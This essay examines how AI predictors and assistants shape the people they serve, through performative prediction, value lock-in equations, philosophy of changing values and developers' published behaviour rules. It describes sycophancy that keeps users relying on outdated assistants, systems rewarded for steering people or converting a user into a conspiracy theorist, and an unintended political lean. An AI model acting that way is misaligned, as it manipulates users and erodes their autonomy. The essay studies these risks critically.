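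### Agreement with a world the system has shaped

At the stable point, the bank's predictions match its records exactly, so an auditor comparing the two would find nothing to correct. Yet the bank's own pricing has raised the default rate among applicants with irregular incomes from 60% to 64.3%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the predictor.

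A preference model could likewise predict users' ratings very well without showing how much of their preference came from getting used to the assistant.

To find that out, the developer would need a baseline, which the framework lacks. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues compare predictors only with one another, never with having no predictor. The starting point of 50% for everyone can't serve as this baseline, because a bank without a predictor might rely on its loan officers, who would distinguish between applicants in their own way.

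Predictions can also prevent the outcomes they describe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an early warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin. If the warnings work, teachers help the pupils at highest risk, more of them graduate, and the warnings look wrong. With *e* = −0.3 in the bank's formula, retraining settles at about 0.077, below the underlying difference of 0.1. A school that judged the system by its accuracy could therefore conclude that it had failed when it had actually helped pupils graduate, just as the bank could see accurate predictions and miss the harm they caused.

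### Two ways to lower error

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting current conditions better, from steering, which is changing conditions to make them easier to predict. The bank's move from 0.143 to 0.25 lowers its error only through steering. On the bank's existing data, the new predictor's error would be 0.2411 instead of 0.2296. Once the bank uses it, applicants' behaviour changes and the error drops to 0.2250.

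A test on old data would therefore reject the steering predictor, but a bank that cared only about accuracy would favour it after a live trial, even if nobody there wanted to influence applicants. The error measure doesn't count how many people with irregular incomes default, or what happens to them afterwards. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Pan and colleagues on a similar problem in generative AI, where feedback can reward a system for behaviour with harmful side effects that accuracy tests don't reveal.

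There are reasons to expect little accidental steering. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated retraining can usually find a stable point quickly if people respond smoothly, but finding the optimal point usually requires exploring how people would respond to every possible predictor. A bank that only retrains would end up at 0.143, even if it started at 0.25. The benefit of steering may also be small. It lowers the bank's error by only 2%, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together under certain conditions.

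The reward for steering people also depends on how much influence a company has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this influence as performative power, the largest average change in people that a company could cause with the actions available to it. A navigation app with millions of users can shift traffic by changing its forecasts, while a small competitor can hardly affect traffic. Under suitable conditions, a company's performative power sets an upper limit on how much it can gain from steering.

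### Responses that change over time

In the bank's case, *e* is 0.3, so each round of retraining leaves 30% of the previous distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining settles if the error measure is well behaved and people's responses are weak enough relative to it, but may never settle if either condition fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case with sudden jumps in which an optimal predictor exists but no stable one does. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a random mixture of predictors can restore an approximate kind of stability however people respond, provided the error measure is convex (roughly, it has a single valley).

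The basic framework has no memory, which is a more serious limitation for assistants. Deploying the same predictor always produces the same data, whether it is new or people have used it for years. But Kentucky's judges responded differently to the same kind of recommendation as time passed, and GPT-4o's users grew attached to it over many months. Perdomo and colleagues also used a formula to simulate how people respond, although they tested their results on a real dataset. The framework can show that a good fit is compatible with harm, but it is of little use for studying slow change.

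### An assistant that learns from the past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, puts time at the centre. It examines value lock-in, a state in which people's values stop adapting because a system keeps reinforcing earlier ones. The model tracks three positions on a scale of values:

- *V* is what the user values now.
- *M* is the assistant's estimate of what she values.
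- *E* is the set of values that would serve her best in current circumstances.

For example, the scale might show how much weight she gives privacy relative to convenience. If cameras and face recognition spread, *E* might move towards privacy. She gradually learns this from experience, but her assistant has learned from her past choices and keeps recommending the convenient option.

Two differential equations describe the process, with a prime for the rate of change over time:

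*V*′ = *a*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*M*′ = *l*(*V* − *M*)

The user's values move towards the assistant's estimate of them at a rate set by *a*, the assistant's influence, and towards current circumstances at a rate set by *w*, her own learning rate. The assistant updates its estimate towards her values at its learning rate, *l*. The full model also includes friends who influence one another and random changes of mind.

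Suppose circumstances move in one direction at a constant speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some distance behind. Setting *M*′ equal to *v* in the assistant's equation gives the gap between them:

*V* − *M* = *v*/*l*.

In the user's equation, *V*′ also equals *v*, and *M* − *V* equals −*v*/*l*. Therefore *v* = −*a*·*v*/*l* + *w*(*E* − *V*), and her lag behind circumstances is

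*E* − *V* = (*a* + *l*)*v*/(*l*·*w*).

The table uses the paper's standard values of *l* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002. The last column applies the same equations to a different situation, in which all three positions start at the same point and circumstances jump once, then stay fixed.

| Assistant's influence (*a*) | User's lag behind circumstances | Gap between user and assistant | Steps for user to make up 90% of a sudden change |
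|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 98 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 240 |

At the highest level of influence, the user is five times as far behind her circumstances as she would be without the assistant's influence. But the gap between her and the assistant is 0.02 in every row, because the assistant is copying someone it has slowed down. A developer who tested the assistant by comparing its estimate with the user's current values would get the same good result at every level of influence. To detect the problem, the developer would have to compare the user with her circumstances or with similar people who had no assistant.

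The importance of the lag depends on how much a mismatch between a person's values and her circumstances reduces her success. In the paper, success is 1 when the two match perfectly and falls as the distance between them grows. With the standard settings, a lag of 0.04 gives a score of 0.997 and a lag of 0.20 gives 0.923. Slow, steady change therefore causes a modest loss, even with strong influence.

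### Simulations of sudden change

Sudden shocks cause more trouble. Tomašev and colleagues simulated populations of usually 1,000 people, each with an assistant and values on 60 scales. In one set of simulations, circumstances jumped by 0.8 units, and the researchers counted the steps until average success returned to 90% of its previous level. Recovery took longer the more influence the assistants had.

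A further run of 150 steps used a larger jump of 1.5 units. People adapted quickly when *a* was 0.1, but when it was 0.5 they remained far from the new circumstances and kept using their assistants heavily. In the paper, people stop using an assistant if its estimate differs too much from their own values, and strong influence keeps this difference from growing. According to the two equations, use would fall to about 72% at its lowest point when *a* is 0.1, but only to 94% when *a* is 0.5. The people whom the assistant holds back most would have the least reason to stop using it, which the paper calls a trust trap.

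However, the trap isn't permanent. The jump came at step 30, leaving 120 steps for recovery. The equations predict that a user with *a* at 0.5 would make up about 63% of the distance in that time, and 90% after about 287 steps. An appendix to the paper proves that the effect of any single shock eventually disappears, whatever the strength of influence. So the paper's "lock-in" is a delay in adapting, though one that outlasts a career or a childhood could still do lasting harm.

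The effect on the user is permanent in an extension where the assistant also moves towards fixed values chosen by its developer. If it moves towards those values as fast as it learns from the user, and the other settings stay at their defaults, the user settles halfway between what suits her circumstances and what the developer chose. Unlike the delay, this effect would show up in a comparison of user and assistant, because the assistant would stay closer to the developer's values than she does.

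### Faster learning and flattery

An assistant that updates its estimate more quickly pulls its user towards a more recent past. In the simulations, recovery became much slower when *a* was above 0.25 and *l* was below 0.1, and faster assistant learning removed much of the delay. Similarly, in the formula for steady change, raising *l* from 0.1 to 0.4 with *a* at 0.4 reduces the user's lag from 0.20 to 0.08. Even instant learning would leave a lag of 0.04, the same as with no influence. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid updating might make a real system swing back and forth.

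The paper proposes an assistant that reduces its influence when its user is out of step with circumstances. In a simulation, this freed users to adapt after a shock. But if the assistant kept learning slowly, its outdated estimate pulled them back when its influence returned, so it also had to learn faster. The paper acknowledges that the assistant can't observe *E* directly and would have to rely on indirect signs. An assistant that misread those signs could reduce its influence at the wrong time, or treat a user's considered disagreement with society as a failure to adapt.

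Sycophancy enters the model as a number, *s*, that hides part of the gap between user and assistant. The probability that she uses the assistant is

exp(−5(1 − *s*)*d*²),

where *d* is the gap. Suppose the assistant learns so slowly that the gap reaches 0.4. Without flattery, she uses it about 45% of the time. If flattery hides 90% of the penalty, with *s* at 0.9, she uses it about 92% of the time. An outdated assistant would then handle many more of her tasks.

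But her use of the assistant doesn't affect *a* in these equations. She feels the same pull whether she almost stops talking to the assistant or it flatters her into constant use. The model therefore shows how flattery can keep people delegating to an outdated assistant, but not that flattery slows the change in their values. It could show that only if the assistant's influence rose and fell with use, which seems more realistic but would also let some users escape by leaving.

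### When circumstances follow the users

The calculations so far treat circumstances as independent of what people think. In practice, laws, workplaces and customs partly follow people's values. Another extension of the model adds a pull on *E* towards the population's average values. If *k* is the strength of that pull and *v* is now the speed at which circumstances would move without it, their actual speed becomes

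*v*/(1 + (*k*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*)).

With *k* at 0.05 and the other parameters at their standard values, circumstances move at half their independent speed when assistants have no influence, at a third when *a* is 0.1, and at a sixth when *a* is 0.4. Assistants hold back their users, who in turn hold back institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

This version most resembles the bank at its stable point. With *a* at 0.4, a user is about 0.033 behind circumstances, compared with 0.20 when circumstances were independent. The gap between her and the assistant shrinks from 0.02 to about 0.003. Both measures look better because everything is moving more slowly. Even comparing users with current circumstances would understate the assistants' effect. A researcher would need to know how society would have changed without the assistants, and a comparison group within the same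 society might not reveal that.

### What the equations take for granted

The most questionable assumption is that circumstances determine the best values. A person scores highest when her values match *E*, however *E* came about. If a government began to persecute a minority and rewarded people for going along, their cooperation would be successful adaptation under the equations, and an assistant that held them back would be harmful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that attachment to earlier values can protect people in such cases, and that their model can't distinguish harmful from beneficial change. The formula for the user's lag remains valid, but calling the lag a loss requires a separate argument about which values should count, and philosophers of value change disagree about that.

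The paper also calls *a* "alignment strength", although *a* measures how strongly the assistant pulls a user towards its record of her past. The name makes the main result, a proof that more alignment strength always lowers success under steady change, sound broader than it is. An assistant can know what a user values and carry out her instructions without trying to influence her, and in the model it does delegated tasks equally faithfully at every level of *a*. The result therefore supports a warning about influence based on old data, not a general objection to aligning assistants closely with their users.

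The model assumes that the assistant's estimate comes only from the user's past and that *E* is always the better target, so influence almost inevitably does harm. The equations are still useful because they give the size of the delay and show that the gap between user and assistant doesn't reveal it, which might not be clear from intuition alone.

Nobody has estimated these quantities from real behaviour. A step has no fixed length, so the 98 steps in the table could mean about three months if each step is a day, or eight years if each is a month. The persuasion experiments with chatbots can't supply a value for *a*, because they measured movement towards positions researchers had chosen, whereas *a* describes a pull towards the user's own earlier views. A suitable experiment would give only some participants an assistant that remembers their past opinions, expose everyone to new circumstances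 and compare how quickly the two groups adapt.

The equations are also linear, so twice the distance always produces twice the pull, which is why users always recover from a single shock. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) instead models a user's beliefs about a particular matter with feedback from a sycophantic assistant, which can create two resting points, one of them delusional. In a model like that, a temporary push could move a user from one resting point to the other, and she might stay there after the push ends. This model is theoretical too, but it shows that the guarantee of recovery depends on the choice of equations.

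*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) goes further towards testing such a theory. It models a population in which people learn from AI and AI learns from people, until they converge on false beliefs. It also examines WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, and finds that the range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. That fits the theory, but the new versions may also have attracted different users or encouraged different tasks. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that anyone's values stopped changing.

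### If the assistant helps users learn

An assistant might also help its user understand her circumstances. It could explain how face recognition works, tell her about a new law or suggest that she talk to people who have dealt with the same problem. In the equations, this would raise *w*, her own learning rate.

With *a* at 0.1, her lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's influence. If the assistant doubles *w* from 0.05 to 0.10, the lag returns to 0.04 and the two effects cancel. If it triples *w*, the lag falls to about 0.027, which is lower than it would be without the assistant. In general, the assistant has to multiply her learning rate by more than 1 + *a*/*l* to leave her better off. With *a* at 0.4, it has to make her learn more than five times as fast. The paper's result that more influence is always worse therefore depends on *w* staying fixed.

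Tomašev and colleagues analyse the opposite possibility, in which the assistant filters what its user sees. If half of what she learns about the world reaches her through the assistant's outdated picture of her values, her effective learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the assistant's effective influence rises from 0.1 to 0.125. Her lag grows from 0.08 to 0.18. If everything she learned came through the assistant, she would stop tracking circumstances altogether.

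The same product might do both. The programmers who asked an assistant for explanations seemed to learn more than those who only had it write or fix their code, and a news summary can introduce a reader to an unfamiliar argument or leave it out. The model can't predict which effect will be larger. The usual comparison between assistant and user wouldn't show this either, because the gap depends only on *v* and *l*. It would be 0.02 both for the user whose learning the assistant had tripled and for the one whose information it had filtered.

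## Which values count after users have changed

Suppose Nora has always written her own letters. She believes a friend deserves the effort, and that searching for words helps her find out what she thinks. Then she starts using an AI assistant that drafts her letters and follows every instruction she gives it. A year later she sends more letters than before, her friends are happy to hear from her, and she no longer sees any point in writing one herself.

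If we judge the assistant by Nora's old values, it has harmed her, but so would anything else that changed her mind, including a good argument. If we judge it by her new values, it has served her well, but then any system could pass by changing its users until they approved of it. This choice doesn't arise in the lock-in equations because they are based on the assumption that circumstances determine which values are best. Without that assumption, someone has to decide whether to judge the letters by Nora's old values or her new ones.

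### Nora's old values and her new ones

Judging by Nora's old values protects her from manipulation so successful that she no longer minds it. But it also lets the values she held on the first day govern the rest of her life. Those values may even have included a wish to change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a man, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity a little more. He could do this by spending time with a friend who has the balance right. If Nora had felt that pride in her letters was keeping her from answering people, she might have welcomed part of the change in advance.

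Judging Nora's assistant by her new values resembles a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein devised for "nudges". A nudge steers people's choices without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. It passes the test if people would afterwards judge themselves better off. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection that Sunstein himself raised jointly with the philosopher L. A. Paul. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers a childless life into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed his values. Nora's approval of her assistant has the same defect. More thought would not fix it, because the test already relies on the judgment of an idealized person with full evidence, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning.

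An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. The nudge to adopt then fails the test, because the man would have objected beforehand. However, Pettigrew has a counterexample to this version too. Someone slightly prefers parenthood at both times, but becoming a parent makes him place a low value on his life in general. Similarly, Nora might slightly prefer assisted letters both at the start and a year later, and so approve at both times, even though by then she has almost stopped caring whether she writes to her friends.

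### Two hypothetical Noras

Another candidate is the set of values Nora would have had without the assistant. A developer could estimate these from a comparison group. Suppose 10 out of 100 keen letter writers lose interest without the assistant and 40 out of 100 lose interest with it. The difference doesn't show whether the extra 30 are worse off. The 10 may have lost interest because they were too tired after work to write, and their values would be a poor standard.

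One could also ask what Nora would want if she were well informed and had thought it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The philosopher Roderick Firth described a more demanding standard, an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that nobody can put a person into such a state to ask her what she wants.

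It is also unclear which of Nora's attitudes reflection should remove. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but cares little about his retired self. Theorists of rationality would disagree about whether this is an error to correct or a preference to respect. Nora's belief that letters should take effort could similarly be a considered view about friendship or a sentimental habit. Whoever designs the reflection has to decide which it is, and that decision may determine the outcome.

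### Why there may be no neutral standpoint

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a deeper reason for doubt. Paul uses the term for experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also alter her core preferences or goals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* explains. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Before the change, a person can't fully imagine the life she is judging, and afterwards she judges it with values that the experience gave her.

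Asking Nora which of her two outlooks she would rather have may not settle the matter, because she might choose whichever one she has when asked. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that a person's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, may also change. Other people's experience won't settle it either. According to the notes to an interview with Paul on Preposterous Universe, people who have made such a choice can't tell us whether it is good from the standpoint of those who haven't. A survey of contented former letter writers would therefore prove little to someone who still enjoys writing.

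According to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul's own answer is that such a choice is rational only if one values discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Bykvist finds this surprising, since one would expect that a person could rationally decline to become a vampire. Paul's answer is meant for someone deciding whether to start, so it gives a developer no way to judge the year that followed.

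Paul's argument applies only partly to Nora. She remembers what writing was like and could write a letter tomorrow, so she knows her old life better than a parent knows the childless life he might have led. The argument is stronger for someone who grew up with an assistant and never wrote to a friend without one.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew thinks a rational choice is still possible. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and has the present self decide on behalf of all of them. Each self assigns a value to a whole course of life. The person multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. On this view, an influence is legitimate if the weighted totals favour it both before and after it happens.

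Suppose that Nora at the start gives a life of writing her own letters a value of 12 and a life with the assistant 8. If she never uses the assistant, she will go on valuing the writing life at 12. If she does use it, she will come to value the assisted life at 16. At the start she gives her present self three times as much weight as her future self, so the assisted life scores

(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 16) = 10.

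That is less than 12. A year later, with three-quarters of the weight on the self who likes the assistant, it scores 14 and she is glad of the change. The influence fails the test, which requires a favourable total at both times.

The result depends on how much she comes to like the assistant. If her later self valued the assisted life at 28, above the tipping point of 24, the first total would be 13 and the influence would pass at both times. In Pettigrew's adoption example, the starting values are also 12 and 8, but the new parent values his life at 128. The first total is then 38, and Pettigrew concludes that the nudge would be legitimate. That may be acceptable for the love of a child, but for a commercial product it means that the more users come to like an assistant, the more easily its influence passes. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a self with morally abhorrent values, but that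 exception would hardly cover fondness for an assistant.

The weights are also hard to establish. Pettigrew thinks that people normally owe every self some weight, and may owe more to a self that made sacrifices or that a decision will greatly affect. Beyond that, they may favour the selves they identify with. An outsider would have to infer Nora's weights from what she says and her past choices, and she may never have set any. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reset their weights at each decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans.

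Pettigrew thinks a government should not exploit unset weights by steering people towards ends they would not have chosen. His main reason is that letting a government shape its citizens' ends is dangerous, and he suggests this reason may also apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant handles much of Nora's correspondence might be such an actor.

### Eight notions of alignment

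Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem by extending the Markov decision process, which researchers often use to describe a system's task. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, and the system's actions can change *θ*, so the system can influence which reward function the person uses to evaluate it. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

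In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He evaluates each action as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, and he evaluates each action when it happens. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first and 100 in each later step, for a total of 100. The system will therefore convert him, although he objects at the start. If only his final evaluation counts, the system will convert him even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives the action that converted him a score of 100.

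Judging by Bob's initial evaluation prevents this if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Serving people's initial wishes can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant pushes him into a life he comes to hate.

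The paper compares eight notions of alignment.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond that, and can still allow unwanted influence |
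| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and still allows influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

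Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also argue that common training methods resemble some of the riskier notions. For example, when annotators compare finished replies, they judge each reply after it may have influenced them, much as in final reward.

Another example in the paper shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired but wants it once she has energy. Her evaluations have the same numbers as Bob's, so a formula that uses only these numbers has to treat both cases alike. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories. Telling the cases apart requires information about what the new values are or how the person acquired them.

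The examples are tiny, and they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Even the most cautious notion has some use in Nora's case. Both Noras would happily let the assistant write letters to the gas company, and they disagree only about letters to friends. An assistant that drafted the gas company letters and left the letters to friends to her would satisfy both. But under ParetoUD, a single possible self who objected to all machine-written letters could rule out even this arrangement.

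### Judging how the change happened

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It argues that to tell them apart, developers have to understand what caused the change. The system should learn from someone's later answers if they differ because she has formed a considered view, but her earlier answers may be the better guide if she has stopped considering all the information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if systems already in use are judged only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, one that respects people's agency looks the same as one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

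A process standard therefore judges how a value changed rather than which value resulted. It might require that the influence was open and worked through reasons, and that the person could go back. Nora's year could have gone in two ways. In one, she knew which sentences came from the assistant, noticed that her friends cared more about hearing from her than about her prose, and sometimes wrote a letter herself to see if she missed it. In the other, drafts appeared before she had typed a word, the assistant praised its own versions over hers, and she gradually stopped trying. She ends up seeing no point in writing letters in both cases, but only the first meets the standard.

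Meeting each requirement takes more than a notice on the screen. In the autocomplete experiments, people who knew about the assistant's bias still shifted towards its position, so openness alone may not protect anyone. Reasons are hard to audit when the influence comes from thousands of small suggestions, none of which is an argument. Reversibility is easier to test, because Nora could spend a month without the assistant and then choose again. She would have recent experience of both ways of living, though her friends might by then expect a reply the same day.

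The main weakness is that people may approve of a process they have learned to accept. After a year of ready-made drafts, Nora may think that saving time is reason enough to stop writing, and that assistants normally write first. Pettigrew describes a similar problem for a common account of autonomy, on which people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on those ends and how they were formed. The man the government nudged into adopting could pass this test, because his reflection starts from the values the nudge gave him.

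Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a similar objection to negotiated standards for AI. A fair procedure may endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. Kazeev and Phan propose instead that AI systems should aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever users reward in the moment. Their proposal would forbid the assistant to tell Nora that her own letters were worse than they were, even if that made her enjoy its drafts more. But it doesn't settle whether she should write to her friends herself, because it uses the user's goal to determine what counts as a good outcome, and Nora's goal has changed.

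A better defence is to set rules for how the assistant may influence its user before she starts using it. Nora could state that it may give her reasons to write less, but may not start drafts unasked or compare its writing with hers. People who have never used the assistant could also review what it did. Both methods give the old standpoint authority over the process, and such rules can become outdated too. But they restrict Nora much less than a rule protecting her old opinion of letters, because they leave her free to change her mind. They also require a record of what the assistant did, since her memory of the year may be as unreliable as her approval of it.

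### When an institution changes its purpose

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew compares a person to a corporate body made up of different selves. Many real institutions have recognised procedures for changing their purposes, an advantage that Nora lacks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could also cover groups, using the group's combined preferences in place of one person's.

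Suppose a charity that has always answered its supporters by hand stops doing so after a year with an AI assistant. If the trustees debated the change, consulted supporters and voted for it, the old purpose should not automatically remain the standard for judging the assistant. An auditor who faulted the assistant for failing to preserve handwritten replies would be overruling a decision the charity was entitled to make. The auditor would have a stronger case if staff had stopped because the software counted replies per hour, and nobody had decided that personal letters no longer mattered.

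A vote is better evidence than silence, but it does not remove the weakness of process standards. The trustees may have relied on the software's own figures, or may have taken office only after the handwritten letters stopped. The people who bear the consequences may also have no vote. In the example of the county that adopts risk scores to keep fewer people in jail, a newly elected government may be entitled to pursue a different policy, but the defendants it then detains can still ask whether voters knew how the scores would be used.

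## Single replies and effects on society

Some of an assistant's effects don't show up when one person, like Nora, looks back over her own year. In an invented example, 100 million voters ask the same assistant about a coming referendum. Its answers are accurate but lean very slightly towards Yes, and because of that lean, one person in 200 votes Yes instead of No. That changes 500,000 votes and moves the margin by a million, since each changed vote leaves one side and joins the other. If No would have won by 50.4 million to 49.6 million, Yes now wins by 50.1 million to 49.9 million.

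Per-interaction alignment means judging a system one reply or one conversation at a time, and by that standard the assistant may have done nothing wrong. Suppose its typical answer gives three arguments for Yes and two for No. A reviewer would have no reason to object, because a short answer has to leave something out. If the assistant favoured Yes in half of its conversations and No in the other half, each answer would look just as acceptable, without any overall lean. The fault is therefore the overall lean, which a reviewer can find only by counting across many conversations.

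Nobody has measured such an effect in a real vote. One in 200 is small compared with what Hackenburg and colleagues found, but they instructed their AI to persuade, and most of its effect faded within months. Voters also hear from campaigns, newspapers and friends.

### Small contributions to a large harm

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can be to blame for a contribution too small to notice. In the best-known example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference a single turn makes, but by the end they are all in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.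 Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubted that such reasoning covers everyday cases. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he considered someone who drives a fuel-hungry car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. Climate change will happen whether or not the driver goes, and this drive alone would not cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong tested a series of moral principles and found none that gave the driver a duty to stay at home. He thought the main duty lay with governments, and that individuals should press them to act.

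In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan answers by looking at expected effects. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers don't affect his orders, but one in 25 triggers a new one, and no customer knows whether she will be the one. Each purchase of a chicken therefore has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25, which is an expected effect of one chicken. By the same arithmetic, each conversation about the referendum has an expected effect of 1/200 of a vote. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has objected that supply chains often absorb small changes in demand, so the expected effect of a purchase may be far below the average. Small changes in the vote also leave a referendum's outcome the same unless the result is close.

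The developer of the assistant sets a single policy for how it answers, and that policy applies to every conversation. The developer therefore resembles Parfit's torturers before they changed their method, when each of them made all thousand turns on one machine. Nobody would excuse such a torturer on the grounds that no single turn hurt. Unlike the Sunday driver, the developer can't rely on Sinnott-Armstrong's defence either, because the 500,000 votes would not have moved without the developer's policy.

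A single policy also means that errors don't cancel out. Suppose each of the 100 million voters instead asked a different friend, who had as much influence as the assistant but leaned one way or the other at random. About 500,000 people would still change their votes, but in both directions. The net shift would typically be around 700 votes, roughly the square root of 500,000.

The comparison with the torturers has limits. They know what their machines do, while a developer may not know that its assistant leans at all. And if five companies of equal size train assistants with the same lean, each can say that its users might have heard the same thing from a competitor. But each company's share would still be 100,000 votes, which is enough to matter.

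### The developers' own rules

Two leading developers have published documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic comes close to the argument about policies in *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, where it writes that because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them what not to combine. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause harm.

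This exercise is about differences between the senders, but in the referendum example all 1,000 could be honest voters, and imagining them would not reveal the lean. Another passage fits the case better, in which Anthropic warns that if Claude nudged people towards its own views, this "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well, and to avoid fostering excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". By default, Claude should keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself and give balanced information. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off this balance for some purposes, such as debate practice.

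That leaves Claude to judge much of what balance requires within a single conversation, without seeing its other answers. Anthropic also offers a test for manipulation, which treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them. An accidental lean would pass this test, because Claude would not be trying to influence anyone and so would have no attempt to disclose.

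Anthropic can see patterns across many conversations and can respond by giving Claude more specific guidelines, some of which it may not publish widely. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, objects that the constitution's section on these guidelines is brief and abstract, and does not make clear what sources they draw on. He adds that the constitution avoids the question of what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with the aim of an information environment that people can trust. His criticism matters here because Anthropic could use these guidelines to correct a lean in Claude's replies but could also introduce one through them.

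OpenAI gives its models less responsibility for judging how their replies affect society. In its *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company promises not to allow the use of its models for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but that the company doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. They should follow a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the models, then instructions from users. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should therefore write one without first raising the ethics of the trade.

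Under these rules, voters' main protection is that models are objective by default, and only an explicit instruction can change this. OpenAI's earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as not steering users with an agenda. OpenAI has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its standing instructions in ChatGPT. But the assistant in the example has no agenda, and nobody intended its lean. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, so any search for such a pattern has to happen elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, but the main changes listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises.

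### Reasons to judge each reply by itself

A voter who asks an assistant about the referendum wants the best answer. If the assistant leaves out a sound argument because too many other people have found it convincing, she gets a worse answer for a reason that has nothing to do with her.

Developers also can't foresee most of what their systems will lead to, so Großmann's objection to judging systems in hindsight applies here too.

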